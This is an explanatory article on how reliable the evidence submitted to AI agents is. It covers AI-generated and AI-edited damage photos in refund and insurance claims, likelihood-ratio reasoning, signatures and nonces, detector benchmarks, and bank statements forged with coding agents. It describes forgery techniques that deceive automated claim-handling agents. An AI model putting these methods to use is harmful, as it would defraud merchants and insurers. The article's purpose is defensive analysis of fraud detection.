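# How forgeable is the evidence people give AI agents?

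## What makes evidence worth checking

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. Businesses now let agents decide refunds, expense claims, loan checks and access requests. An agent handling such a request cannot pick up the goods or meet the claimant (the person making the claim), so it asks for proof, which arrives as a digital file. Generative AI can now produce most kinds of file on request. How far the agent should believe the claimant therefore depends on what its check of the file establishes and how hard it would be for a liar to pass that check.

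HelloRep's *Handle Damaged Product Reports Automatically with the Damaged Order Support Skill* is a help page for shops that use the vendor's customer-service agent. In one of its examples, a buyer reports that a coffee mug arrived with a cracked handle. The agent asks for the order number and a second identifier, such as an email address or ZIP code, and then for photographs of the mug and its packaging. It compares the photographs with the product in the order, looks for the damage the buyer described and judges whether the pictures are clear enough. If the buyer wrote within the shop's time limit, which is seven days from delivery by default, the agent pays the refund. The exchange takes two to three minutes. A shop can have the agent pass the case to a person instead. HelloRep presents the photo step as protection against fraud, but none of the checks it lists covers where a photograph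 came from.

The party that accepts a buyer's photograph often isn't the one that pays for a wrong refund. The merchant pays, but on a marketplace the platform writes the rules, and its agent may issue a refund over the merchant's objection. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers. Some described platform chatbots that mistook AI-generated images for real defects, and automated refunds that went out before the merchant could inspect anything. The carrier and the bank are also involved, and they hold separate records of the parcel and the payment.

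Photographs of damage are only one kind of evidence. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a note by the law firm Debevoise, gives everyday examples of images that people rely on to make decisions: a passport photo used to open an account, a picture of a cheque, and a snapshot of a lunch receipt. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, adds carriers' shipping documents and screenshots of chats in which a merchant appears to approve a refund. Machines produce some evidence with less human involvement. Computer systems write logs as they run. Content Credentials are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. In remote attestation, a device's hardware signs a statement about what software the device is running.

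### Authenticity, relevance and truth

For any of these items, an agent may want to know whether it is authentic, meaning it comes from the source it names and nobody has altered it; whether it is relevant, meaning it concerns this claimant and this event; and whether the claim is true.

Suppose a buyer whose mug arrived intact finds a stranger's photograph online of the same model with its handle broken off, and submits it as proof of damage. The photograph is real and unedited, so a perfect detector of AI images would correctly accept it. It would also pass the checks that HelloRep lists, because the product matches, the damage is visible and the picture is sharp. But it shows someone else's mug, and the claim is false. The order number and ZIP code only connect the buyer to the order, so nothing links the photograph to the mug that was delivered.

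A buyer can also break the mug deliberately. Merchants told Zhang and colleagues about customers who ripped holes in clothing or smashed mirrors, then photographed the damage. These photographs are authentic and show the items the merchants shipped. Only the customer's account of how the damage happened is false, so even the best examination of the image will find nothing wrong.

Forged evidence can also accompany a true claim. Debevoise discusses policyholders with real damage who use AI to make it look worse, which leaves the insurer to decide whether to pay the honest part of the claim or refuse all of it. Similarly, a buyer might throw away the broken mug before anyone asks for a picture, and then generate one. The shop may reasonably refuse to pay on such evidence, but it would be wrong to conclude that the mug arrived whole.

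In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of current image generators, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether an image's origin is disclosed, how the image was made, and whether what it depicts is true. In one of their cases, a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing was labeled as AI-generated, but the authorities still detained its publisher because the emergency was false despite the accurate label. They also point out that a valid Content Credential can document how a file was made, but the depicted event still needs to be confirmed from another source.

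### How far a passing check should move belief

A photograph that cannot prove the claim may still be worth asking for. Its worth lies in a comparison between honest and dishonest claimants, which the likelihood ratio expresses: how much more often a true claim than a false one yields the evidence seen. An agent should combine it with what it knew beforehand by this rule:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

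The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the agent looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The rule is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. It comes from dividing the probability that a claim is true and comes with a passing photograph, P(true) × P(pass given true), by the probability that a claim is false and comes with one, P(false) × P(pass given false).

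Suppose 5% of damage claims are false, so the prior odds that a claim is true are 19 to 1. (The figures here are illustrative; real rates of refund fraud vary and are hard to measure.) Suppose also that 95% of honest claimants can supply a photograph that passes, and the other 5% have a bad camera or threw the item away. If 90% of dishonest claimants can supply one too, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and a passing photograph raises the odds only to about 20 to 1. If only 5% of dishonest claimants can, the ratio is 19 and the odds rise to 361 to 1.

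| | 90% of dishonest claimants can pass | 5% can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.06 | 19 |
| False claims among those that pass | 4.75% | about 0.3% |
| False claims among those that fail | about 9.5% | 50% |

In the left-hand column, the agent has made every buyer take a picture and has reduced the share of false claims only from 5% to 4.75%. If it now records those claims as verified, it creates false assurance, meaning more confidence in a claim than the check justifies. If liars pass nearly as often as honest people do, a pass carries almost no information, no matter how lifelike the pictures are or how carefully the agent studied them.

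The bottom row shows that even with the strong check, half of the claimants who fail are honest, because far more claimants were honest to begin with. Out of 10,000 claims, 475 honest buyers and 475 dishonest ones fail. An agent that refuses everyone who fails will turn away those 475 honest buyers, and Debevoise warns insurers against this kind of overcorrection.

The rule uses the share of dishonest *claimants* who pass the check (the 90% and the 5%). It is easy to mistake this for a detector's false acceptance rate, which is the share of forged *items* that the detector accepts as authentic. Suppose a detector accepts only 5% of generated images and has a false rejection rate (the share of authentic items that it rejects as forged) of 5% as well. The right-hand column would apply if every dishonest buyer sent a generated image. But if half of them instead send an untouched photograph of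 a stranger's mug, half of all dishonest buyers pass. The likelihood ratio drops from 19 to 1.9, and 2.7% of the passing claims are false.

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if a liar who succeeds with one item is no more likely to succeed with the next. Under that condition, a second photograph with a ratio of 19 would raise the odds from 361 to 1 to 6,859 to 1. The condition is doubtful for generated images. Wu and colleagues point out that current image generators can keep a person or object consistent across a series of pictures made from the same reference images, so agreement between the pictures is weak corroboration. If everyone who could forge the first picture can forge the second, and every honest buyer can take a second, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent learns nothing more from it.

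### What a forgery costs

Where the dishonest share is low, it is mostly because of the money, skill, time and risk needed to make false evidence that passes a given check. Faking a plain photograph of damage now takes almost no money or skill. Roque (2026), in *Can a Small Home-Goods Shop Replace Its Product Shoot With AI Images?*, paid $0.61 for 27 generated product pictures, a little over two cents each. The article is a light one and the pictures were for marketing, but a forger would pay about the same. According to Practical Ecommerce, a ten-word prompt is enough to produce a convincing photograph of broken glass.

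Technology has changed the forger's risk least, and that risk was always low in small refund disputes. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that buyers bet on the shop being unable to tell, since they get the money if the claim succeeds and still have the goods if it fails. Another said that more people join in as the tools get easier to use. If that is right, easier forgery affects both terms of the rule, pushing the likelihood ratio towards 1 and worsening the prior odds. If the share of false claims doubled to 10%, 9.5% of the claims that passed the weak check in the left-hand column would be false. These accounts come from interviews with people on the losing side of the disputes, though, and some of the merchants said they could not prove that a given picture was AI-made.

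How hard evidence is to forge depends on the check it has to pass, so a different request can change the difficulty abruptly. NDTV's *Chinese Consumers Use AI To Fake Damaged Goods And Claim Refunds*, citing the South China Morning Post, describes a buyer who sent a seller of ceramic mugs a picture of a mug covered in web-like cracks. The seller asked for a video, and the buyer dropped the claim at once. An AI detector later put the probability that the photograph was artificial at 92%. That figure concerns only the photograph's authenticity, and its reliability depends on how well the detector performs on genuine photographs.

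A refusal is sometimes only weak evidence that a claim is false. A merchant told Zhang and colleagues that customers mostly declined to make real-time unboxing videos. If 60% of honest buyers and 95% of dishonest ones would refuse a video, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.63. If the odds that the claim is true were 19 to 1 before the refusal, they would fall to 12 to 1, so the claim would still very probably be true.

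Who is doing the forging matters as much as what they forge. It helps to keep three levels apart.

- **A casual user of a chatbot** has a phone, a few minutes and no special knowledge. This person can generate or edit an image, reuse one from the web, or break the mug, and will often give up when the agent asks for something unfamiliar.
- **A paid or organised fraudster** treats claims as a business. Zhang and colleagues report groups with many accounts on grey-market phone numbers, and "refund-fraud-as-a-service" software that circulates on messaging platforms. One manipulated photograph supported claims against four shops at once. Someone working at this scale can spend days learning to beat one check, because the cost spreads over hundreds of claims.
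- **A skilled attacker with physical access to hardware** has a device whose signed output the agent trusts, along with the equipment and knowledge to tamper with it. The aim might be to get at the secret key inside, or to make a camera sign a picture that its sensor never took.

A hardware attack isn't worth the effort for a false claim about one mug, but it may be if a single stolen key can sign ten thousand claims. The cryptography described next is partly meant to limit how many false claims one successful attack can support.

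### Hashes, signatures, certificates, revocation and nonces

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one pixel of the mug photograph produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Hashes are therefore good for telling whether two copies are identical. Anyone can calculate them, so a hash alone doesn't show who made the file. If a messaging app compresses the photograph again, the hash will no longer match, even though the picture looks the same.

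A *digital signature* also gives evidence of who signed a file. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. Software calculates the file's hash and combines it with the secret key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm which key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. The signature identifies a key rather than a person, so a thief who copies the secret key can produce signatures that no check can distinguish from the owner's.

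All this assumes that nobody can work out the secret key, or sign without it, by mathematics alone. Findings from 2026 give some reason to doubt that. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack, found with the company's own AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system was using. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, explains that an outsider can confirm such an attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and checking whether it recovers keys and signs messages of the outsider's choosing. A similar attack on a widely used scheme would make everything signed under it far easier to forge, without opening any hardware. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed weaknesses in some of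 the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. For now a valid signature remains strong evidence of which key signed a file, but a system that relies on signatures needs a way to switch algorithms.

A public key is only a long number, so the agent also needs to know whose it is. A *certificate* is a statement that a public key belongs to a particular camera maker, bank or website, signed by an organisation the agent already trusts. The agent checks the signature on the photograph with the public key, then checks the signature on the certificate. The name on the certificate can be no more reliable than the checks the organisation made before issuing it.

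*Revocation* is the withdrawal of a certificate before it expires, typically because someone has stolen the key. The issuer publishes a notice, and an agent that doesn't check for it will keep accepting the thief's signatures. Revocation limits what an attacker gains from a hardware attack, because the stolen key is usable only until the issuer notices the theft and agents act on the notice.

A signature alone doesn't prevent replay, in which someone presents a valid signed item a second time. A buyer could send the same signed photograph of a cracked mug to four shops, and it would pass the signature check at each one. To prevent this, the agent can send a *nonce*, a fresh random number, with its request and require the signed reply to include it. An old reply contains an old number, so the agent can reject it, and nobody can sign the new number without the secret key. If the agent instead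 asks the buyer to photograph the mug beside a handwritten code, it can rule out a picture copied unaltered from the web, but a buyer with an image editor can add the code.

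## Photographs of damage, goods and scenes

Few of the photographs sent to refund or claims agents carry a digital signature or include a one-time code that the agent asked for. For the rest, the agent can check only the image, its metadata and any other copies it can find. Which of these helps to detect a fake depends on how the claimant made it.

### Ways to make a false photograph

A claimant can use an image generator to turn a typed description into an entire photograph of a broken object that never existed. Because the generator computes every pixel, any statistical regularity it leaves runs through the whole image, and detection software can learn the pattern from enough examples. People mostly can't see such patterns, but they notice when objects behave oddly. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues about a plastic phone case that had supposedly snapped neatly across the middle, which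 seemed unreasonable for plastic. A platform worker grew suspicious of a cracked egg because the edges of the cracks were too regular.

A generated file also lacks genuine Exif data, the record of camera model, time and settings that a phone writes into each photograph. Some of the platform workers look for this data, but it is poor evidence whether present or missing, because anyone can write false values into a file and many messaging apps strip the data from real photographs.

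A claimant who edits starts with a genuine photograph of the item that arrived and asks an AI editor to add damage or make existing damage worse. Zhang and colleagues heard about mould on durians, cracks along the edge of a shoe, and a red product that a buyer turned pink to claim that it didn't match the listing. SAS, in *The new face of insurance fraud?*, calls such pictures "hybrid" images and gives the example of a scratched bumper with exaggerated damage. SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, says these are harder for claims handlers to spot. That is plausible, because most of the picture is real, including the product and the room around it. The traces of editing lie in and around the altered patch, where the texture, sensor noise or compression may not match the rest.

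When someone reuses an old photograph of real damage, the pixels don't reveal the reuse, so checkers have to look for another copy. A reverse image search may turn up one that predates the claim, and a platform or insurer can also search its own past claims. The comparison has to tolerate cropping and compression, which change a file's hash. The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed described an unfinished reverse-search database with limited coverage, so some merchants post suspicious pictures in group chats and ask whether anyone has seen them. One platform worker said the repeated flaws became obvious only when staff reviewed a batch of cases together. None of these methods helps against a newly generated picture, which has no earlier copy.

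When a buyer has broken an item on purpose, the shop can question only the buyer's account of how it broke. One merchant described a buyer who damaged a single part of a necklace and left the rest reusable. A clothing seller rejected a claim about a detached zip because the zip is completely embedded in the garment and could not have fallen off a new one. A toy seller turns down claims when the damage is more severe than normal use would cause. These judgements require knowledge of the product, so software that examines only the image file cannot make them.

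### How well people and AI models recognise generated photographs

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, measured how often people and AI models recognise the first kind of forgery, a picture generated whole. They collected 200 real photographs of the sort that people submit in small disputes, 20 in each of ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food, clothing defects and receipts. They left out anything that looked like a studio shot. The language model GPT-4o then described each photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it, including any poor lighting and clutter. Six image generators each produced one picture from every prompt, and the resulting 1,200 images and the 200 real ones make up a collection called SLED-1400. The researchers did not pick out the best results, so a forger who generates five versions and sends the most convincing one might do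 better.

In the human part of the study, 136 adults without forensic training each judged ten real and ten generated pictures. They knew that some might be generated, and they could not zoom in. Excluding the 5.4% of answers that were "unsure", they were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They rejected 35.8% of the real photographs and accepted 34.6% of the generated ones. Accuracy didn't improve during the session. It was 72.0% among the fastest fifth of responses and 60.6% among the slowest, presumably because people spent longer on the hard pictures.

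Real receipts fared worst, with participants rejecting 51.3% of them while accepting 29.1% of the generated ones. Their comments show that they mistook creases, warped paper and uneven print, which are ordinary in a crumpled till receipt, for signs of AI. In the terms of the previous section, a verdict of "fake" from one of these participants has a likelihood ratio of 0.513 ÷ 0.709, or about 0.72. If the odds that a claim is true were 19 to 1, that verdict should lower them only to about 14 to 1. A reviewer who refuses such claims on this basis would be refusing an honest person about 14 times in 15.

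Tan and colleagues then gave all 1,400 pictures to four multimodal models, which take both images and text as input: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. They asked the models directly whether each picture was real or AI-generated. No model called a real photograph AI-generated. The share of generated pictures they caught ranged from 32% (GPT-5.1) to 58% (Gemini 3 Flash), and it depended far more on which generator had produced the picture than on what the picture showed.

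| Image generator | Caught by people | Caught by models (average) | Likelihood ratio of a person's "real" | Likelihood ratio of a model's "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 3.8 | 7.4 |
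| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 9.2 | 42 |

The last two columns show the share of real photographs accepted divided by the share of generated ones accepted. For the models, this ratio is 1.00 ÷ (1 − 0.059), or about 1.06, with images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 1.00 ÷ (1 − 0.976), or about 42, with images from Qwen-Image-Plus. The ratios apply to claims only if all honest claimants send genuine photographs and all dishonest ones use the same generator as the test.

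If the odds that a photo is real start at 19 to 1, a "real" verdict raises them to about 20 to 1 when forgers use Gemini-3-Pro-Image and to about 790 to 1 when they use Qwen-Image-Plus. The agent gets the same verdict either way and usually doesn't know which generator was used. Forgers choose the generator, and anyone who tries two or three will find that some pass the check more easily. An agent should therefore base its estimate on the top rows of the table, where the check barely changes the odds.

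People did somewhat better than the models on the hardest images, but they turned away more than a third of honest claimants, which would be unacceptable for a shop. Still, their better result means that invisible forgeries can't fully explain the models' low catch rate. Tan and colleagues think the models call a picture synthetic only on strong evidence, perhaps because their training penalised false accusations. To support this, they combined each model's verdict and stated confidence into a suspicion score. When they compared the scores for a generated picture and a real one, Gemini 3 Flash's score was higher for the generated picture 81% of the time, against 69% for people. A lower threshold would catch more forgeries, but it would also end the perfect record on real photographs.

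None of the four models rejected a real photograph, but they all judged the same 200 pictures, so the true false rejection rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The pictures also came from public datasets and web searches, so the models may have seen some of them in training and done better on them than they would on new photographs. If the true rate were 1.5%, a verdict of "synthetic" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.015 ÷ 0.059, or about 0.25, when the forgers use Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Odds of 19 to 1 that a photograph is real would fall to nearly 5 to 1, which still favours the claimant. The same verdict would count much more heavily against the claimant if forgers used a generator whose images the models catch easily.

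### Confidence, explanations and second opinions

In SLED-1400, the models' accuracy fell as their stated confidence rose, so an operator who trusted an agent's most confident verdicts would have favored the less accurate ones. The models' average confidence was between 6.4 and 6.8 on a seven-point scale. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at level 5 and 29% at level 7, and Qwen3-VL dropped from 66% to 21%. The participants' confidence, unlike the models', tracked their accuracy.

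This is partly because six out of seven pictures in the test were generated, so a model that confidently labels pictures real by default is wrong most of the time. In a shop where 95% of claims are honest, the same label would usually be right, but only because most customers are honest. The model's stated confidence would still give the shop no new information.

The models' written explanations are no better as a guide. When GPT-5.1 classified a picture as real, 96% of its explanations relied on stock phrases about natural textures and the absence of AI artifacts, and mentioned nothing specific to the image. One generated picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models classified it as real with a confidence of 6 or 7. Around one in five human comments appealed to intuition or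 everyday experience, while the models' explanations almost never did. Merchants also draw on everyday experience when they doubt a photograph of a neatly snapped phone case.

Asking a second model helps less than one would expect, because the models tend to miss the same generated images. All four missed 38.8% of them, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent. People's errors overlapped much less with the models' errors, so adding a human reviewer helps more than adding another model. On 18.8% of the images, most of the models were wrong but most of the human judgements were right. The reverse was true for 10.4%, and both majorities were wrong on a further 15.2%.

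All these figures are for pictures generated entirely by AI. The study didn't include real photographs with damage edited in, reused pictures or staged damage, so its rates do not transfer to those. Its participants were lay people with no case history, and an experienced claims handler might do better. Most participants wrote their comments in Chinese, so if many of the receipts were in other languages, that could also have made the receipts look strange to them. However, the researchers had warned participants about AI images and had asked the models directly to look for them. An agent asked only to check whether a photograph matches the order would probably catch fewer.

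Generators newer than those in SLED-1400 are also available. Wu and colleagues' list of models available in October 2026 includes GPT Image 2.5, Nano Banana 2, Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro and FLUX 3. Tan and colleagues expected new releases to change their exact numbers within weeks. Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest to detect of the six generators they tested, is still on Wu and colleagues' list under its product name, Nano Banana Pro. The multimodal models used as judges are also out of date, and newer ones may catch more forgeries. They would have to catch far more to make much difference, because a model that accepts every real photograph and catches half the forgeries still gives a ratio of only 2.

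### What specialised detectors add

A specialised detector learns from large collections of real and fake images and gives each new picture a score. The operator sets a threshold, and the detector rejects any picture that scores above it. Tan and colleagues tested three public detectors, based on methods from 2020 to 2023, on SLED-1400. Each accepted at least 97.5% of the real photographs, but of the 1,200 generated images, UnivFD caught none, CNNDetect caught 1.2% and the third, a fine-tuned vision model, caught 9.2%.

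Newer software scores much better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (Ant Group's GuangJian Team, 2026) describes DeFakerOne, a detector trained on 12.5 million examples, including forged documents, swapped faces, edited photographs and wholly generated images. The detector prompts a multimodal model with a question, such as whether the image shows signs of tampering. It then adds up the probabilities that the first word of the answer will be one of four affirmative words, does the same for four negative words, and bases its verdict on the higher total. A second component marks the pixels that appear altered.

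The team reports 95.77% accuracy on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, while several rival detectors stayed below 51%. The detector got 68 of 71 pictures right, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 99%. Only a fifth of the pictures are natural scenes, and the rest are documents, faces, posters, social-media screens and general AI art. All 71 are generated, which is a more serious problem for anyone handling claims, because a program that called every image fake would score 100%. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the detector rejects real photographs, and without that rate nobody can calculate how likely a rejected picture is to be fake.

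The team's larger tests do include genuine images. On OpenMMSec, a public collection that covers the same broad kinds of forgery, DeFakerOne averaged 91.8% accuracy. The team then degraded the images in ways that resemble what apps and upload forms do to photographs, at several strengths each. Average accuracy fell to 76.16% under JPEG compression, 69.23% under resizing and 65.32% with added noise. The other detectors did worse under all three, and the best of them reached about 63% under compression.

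The published averages do not separate false acceptances from false rejections. If the two rates were equal, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be about 11 on clean images, 3.2 on compressed ones and 1.9 on noisy ones. These rough figures suggest why a claims system should keep the original upload and run the detector on it before its own software shrinks the picture. The system cannot undo compression that happened before the image reached it.

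Scores also vary a great deal with the source of the pictures. DeFakerOne scored 99.7% on one public collection of generated images, GenImage, but 84.7% on another called Chameleon and 65.7% on a third, BFree-Online, where an older rival scored 78.6%. Ant Group keeps retraining the detector to handle new generators. When a new model appears, an automated pipeline uses it to produce a batch of images and adds them to the training data. This approach seems sensible, but it means that a detector's scores soon become outdated. OpenAI has already followed GPT-Image-2 with GPT Image 2.5, and DeFakerOne's score on the older model doesn't establish how well it detects images from the newer one. More training data does not always help, either. Detection of forged faces got worse by 4.9% when the team added about 14 million face forgeries to the training set.

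Edited photographs remain harder to detect than generated ones. Training the detector on the outlines of altered regions, as well as on whole-image labels, improved its results on local edits by only 3.3 percentage points on average. On CocoGlide, a set of photographs in which a generator has filled in part of the scene, DeFakerOne ranks an altered picture as more suspicious than an untouched one about 76% of the time. When marking the altered region in natural photographs, it averaged 67.4% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed pixels and false alarms. These less reassuring figures, rather than the 95.77%, are the relevant ones for an insurance claim in which the car is real but someone has edited the photograph to deepen the dent.

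A more capable general model isn't necessarily a better detector. When DeFakerOne's developers rebuilt it on two newer general-purpose models, its performance on documents dropped by 10% and 13%. They attribute the drops to how newer models condense images to save computation, which can discard the faint edges and textures that reveal an edit. This loss of detail might also explain part of the multimodal models' trouble with SLED-1400, though nobody has tested that directly.

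Once people expect forgeries, they start to mistake real pictures for fakes. *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that a director of investigation at a British claims firm is worried that genuine footage is already being rejected as AI-generated. This is one investigator's concern and the article gives no rate, but it fits what happened with the receipts.

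### Fabricated damage in Chinese refund claims

Test scores don't cover how shops and platforms handle suspicious pictures. Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of this, based on interviews with 17 people who had experience as merchants and 13 who had experience on the platform side, with one person counted in both groups. The merchants sold food, clothing, cosmetics and general goods, mostly through Taobao, Pinduoduo and Douyin.

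Most of the checking they described was improvised. Staff zoom in on edges and blocks of colour in Photoshop, ask colleagues, or request more angles and a video. Some run the picture through a general AI tool but don't much trust the answer. One merchant's detection tool mainly looked for watermarks, and found nothing once a buyer had removed the mark. Interviewees disagreed about how well these checks work. One platform worker said that buyers usually cannot fabricate the extra pictures and videos, while another said that AI images had become so deceptive that judging them alone was often impossible. Both may be right about the buyers they dealt with, since buyers who give up when asked for a second picture are easier to catch than others.

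Many claims never reach this stage. One platform worker said that requests for a refund without a return are basically approved automatically if they do not exceed 20 yuan (about $3), and that the platform treats the money as an internal loss. Another said that a case goes through by default unless staff can find a problem with the evidence. A better detector would save very little on claims this small. Ten minutes spent on a photograph is not worthwhile for a fruit seller who makes about one yuan on an order, and 12 of the 17 merchants complained that producing counter-evidence took them far more effort than the claim took the buyer.

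Damage claims are especially hard to check for fresh food. A furniture shop can film an item before it ships and compare the film with the buyer's photograph. But fruit can rot in transit, so a picture of fresh fruit at the warehouse does not disprove a picture of mouldy fruit on delivery.

The interviews by Zhang and colleagues are good evidence that buyers use these methods and that platforms sometimes pay. However, the researchers did not interview any buyers or examine the disputed images themselves. They also state that their sample cannot show how common the fraud is, so an agent cannot take its prior odds of fraud from this study.

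### How common false photographs are

No reliable figure exists for the share of refund or insurance claims that rest on a false photograph, and most published numbers cover broader categories of fraud. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* reports that American retailers took back about $849.9 billion of goods in 2025, and that about 9% of those returns, or roughly $76 billion, were fraudulent. The estimate comes from the National Retail Federation, a trade body, and Happy Returns, a company that handles returns for shops. It covers every kind of return fraud, including kinds that involve no photograph. Armando Roggio, who wrote the article, found no credible data on how much American refund fraud involves AI, but he names two retailers, Bogg Bag and Boll & Branch, that have received AI-falsified proof.

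SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat*, an article about AI-generated images, puts the cost of fraud to American consumers at $308.6 billion a year. That figure covers all insurance fraud, but a reader could easily take it as a measure of fraud involving such images, which SAS sells software to detect.

An insurer's own records are a better source, although insurers have reasons to publicise their vigilance. Aviva (2026), a large British insurer, identified more than 18,400 suspect claims in 2025, worth £233 million, an average of about £12,700. The total is a record partly because it includes the Direct Line brands for the first time. Aviva reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but doesn't say how many. It also describes a shift from staged collisions to exaggerated damage and repair costs, and a 15%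 rise in home insurance fraud, often within otherwise legitimate claims. Edited photographs would be most useful to claimants who exaggerate, and detectors are weakest on this kind of fraud.

Counts like Aviva's include only the fraud that the insurer caught or suspected. A claim that succeeds with a false photograph is recorded as genuine. If detection improves, the reported number can rise even as actual fraud falls. Collections of news stories don't show what share of claims are false. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms*, confirms that journalists have reported such claims on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac, but doesn't give the number of honest claims those companies handled in the same period. Wu and colleagues similarly conclude that public reporting on image generators documents cases of misuse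 but cannot measure how often it occurs.

Generated images may not yet be the main problem. Insurance Business' *Sword of Damocles falls* reports the view of Gill, who leads counter-fraud work at the Insurance Council of Australia, that organised criminals in Australia are "very organised but not particularly sophisticated" and recycle the same vehicles, injury claims and photographs of damage. That is one official's judgement, and it may not hold for small refunds, where a buyer with a phone can generate a new picture in seconds. Where it does hold, insurers would gain more from searching each other's past claims than from a better AI detector, because the recycled photographs are real.

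## Receipts, statements, identity documents and screenshots

Claims about money or identity usually rest on documents, such as a receipt for an expense, a bank statement for a loan, or a passport for a new account. Detectors of fake photographs have mostly learned from camera images, which carry traces of a lens and a sensor. A *born-digital* document, which is made entirely in software, has no such traces. A bank's software places letters from a font on a perfectly white page, and a forger's software can do the same. The regularity that might show a photograph was generated is normal in a genuine statement.

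Statements and payslips are mostly sent as PDFs. A PDF stores much of a page as instructions to draw characters in a given font at a given position, so an editing program can change a name and leave everything around it as the bank made it. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, did this to 47 genuine documents from 12 banks, employers and other issuers. AI coding agents using the team's own PDF editor replaced the real account holders with three invented loan applicants, producing 134 forged files. The fonts, the layout, and every amount, date and balance stayed the same. *Agents That Edit Documents*, an earlier paper by an overlapping group, showed that coding agents can make requested edits to real financial PDFs. A forger with an agent and a suitable tool no longer needs to understand the file format.

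A screenshot records only what a screen showed, and the device's owner controls the screen. For example, a browser lets its user change the words on a page after it has loaded. If someone alters a bank page this way and then takes a screenshot, no examination of the pixels will find an edit, because the image itself was never edited.

Someone with a doctored PDF can often choose whether to send the file, a screenshot of it or a photograph of a printout. Each conversion destroys some of the evidence that a checker might use, so an agent that accepts all three lets a forger send whichever is hardest to check.

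### What the page looks like

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, measured how much harder AI-made documents are to detect than AI-made scenes. They took 545 camera photographs of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes, and had the same image generators remake both sets at the same settings. They adjusted each of six detectors to reject 5% of the genuine images. One of the strongest, DDA, caught 72.7% of the remade scenes but only 59.4% of the remade documents. A genuine scene was therefore about 3.5 times as likely to pass as a remade one (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.273), and a genuine document about 2.3 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.406).

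The difference seems to come from the blank paper. Traces of generation are concentrated around the edges of letters, while large areas of plain background contain little that a detector can use. Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, which on a receipt may be mostly white. When Fu and colleagues had their own detector examine the densest text instead, its average accuracy rose from 69.5% to 79.1%.

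Dense text also lowers detectors' scores. To keep rejecting 5% of genuine images, a detector called B-Free needed a threshold of 0.78 on blank regions and 0.21 on dense text. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 will reject too many genuine documents with little text and miss forgeries in dense ones, even if the detector can tell genuine images from forged ones. DOCFORGE-BENCH, another 2026 benchmark, tests detectors on tampered text, receipts and identity documents without adapting them first.

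Fu and colleagues' main collection, AIGDoc, contains 27,000 document images made or edited by AI. Each test has equal numbers of real and fake images, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the accuracy of nine existing detectors and of one that the team trained on photographed documents.

| Forged documents | Lowest of nine detectors | Highest of nine | Trained on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
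| Generated whole by GPT-Image-2 | 47.0% | 74.2% | 83.9% |
| Generated whole by Nano Banana 2 | 46.2% | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| Photographed page, edited by Qwen-Image-Edit | 49.8% | 82.2% | 97.3% |
| Photographed page, edited by Nano Banana 2 | 45.0% | 54.9% | 60.6% |
| Born-digital page, edited by Qwen-Image-Edit | 8.3% | 50.1% | 65.6% |
| Born-digital page, edited by Nano Banana 2 | 17.5% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

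Over all 17 tests, the best existing detector averaged 70.2% and the specially trained one 85.3%. Those averages hide the results that matter most for bank statements, which are in the last two rows. On born-digital pages, none of the nine existing detectors beat guessing by more than about one percentage point, and several did far worse. An accuracy well below 50% means that the detector flagged genuine pages as fake more often than edited ones, so a pass from it should slightly *lower* an agent's belief in the document. Perhaps detectors trained on camera images misclassify clean digital pages as synthetic. Reversing the verdicts of the detector that scored 8.3% would have made it right 91.7% of the time, but would not have helped with the other editor, where it scored 50.9%.

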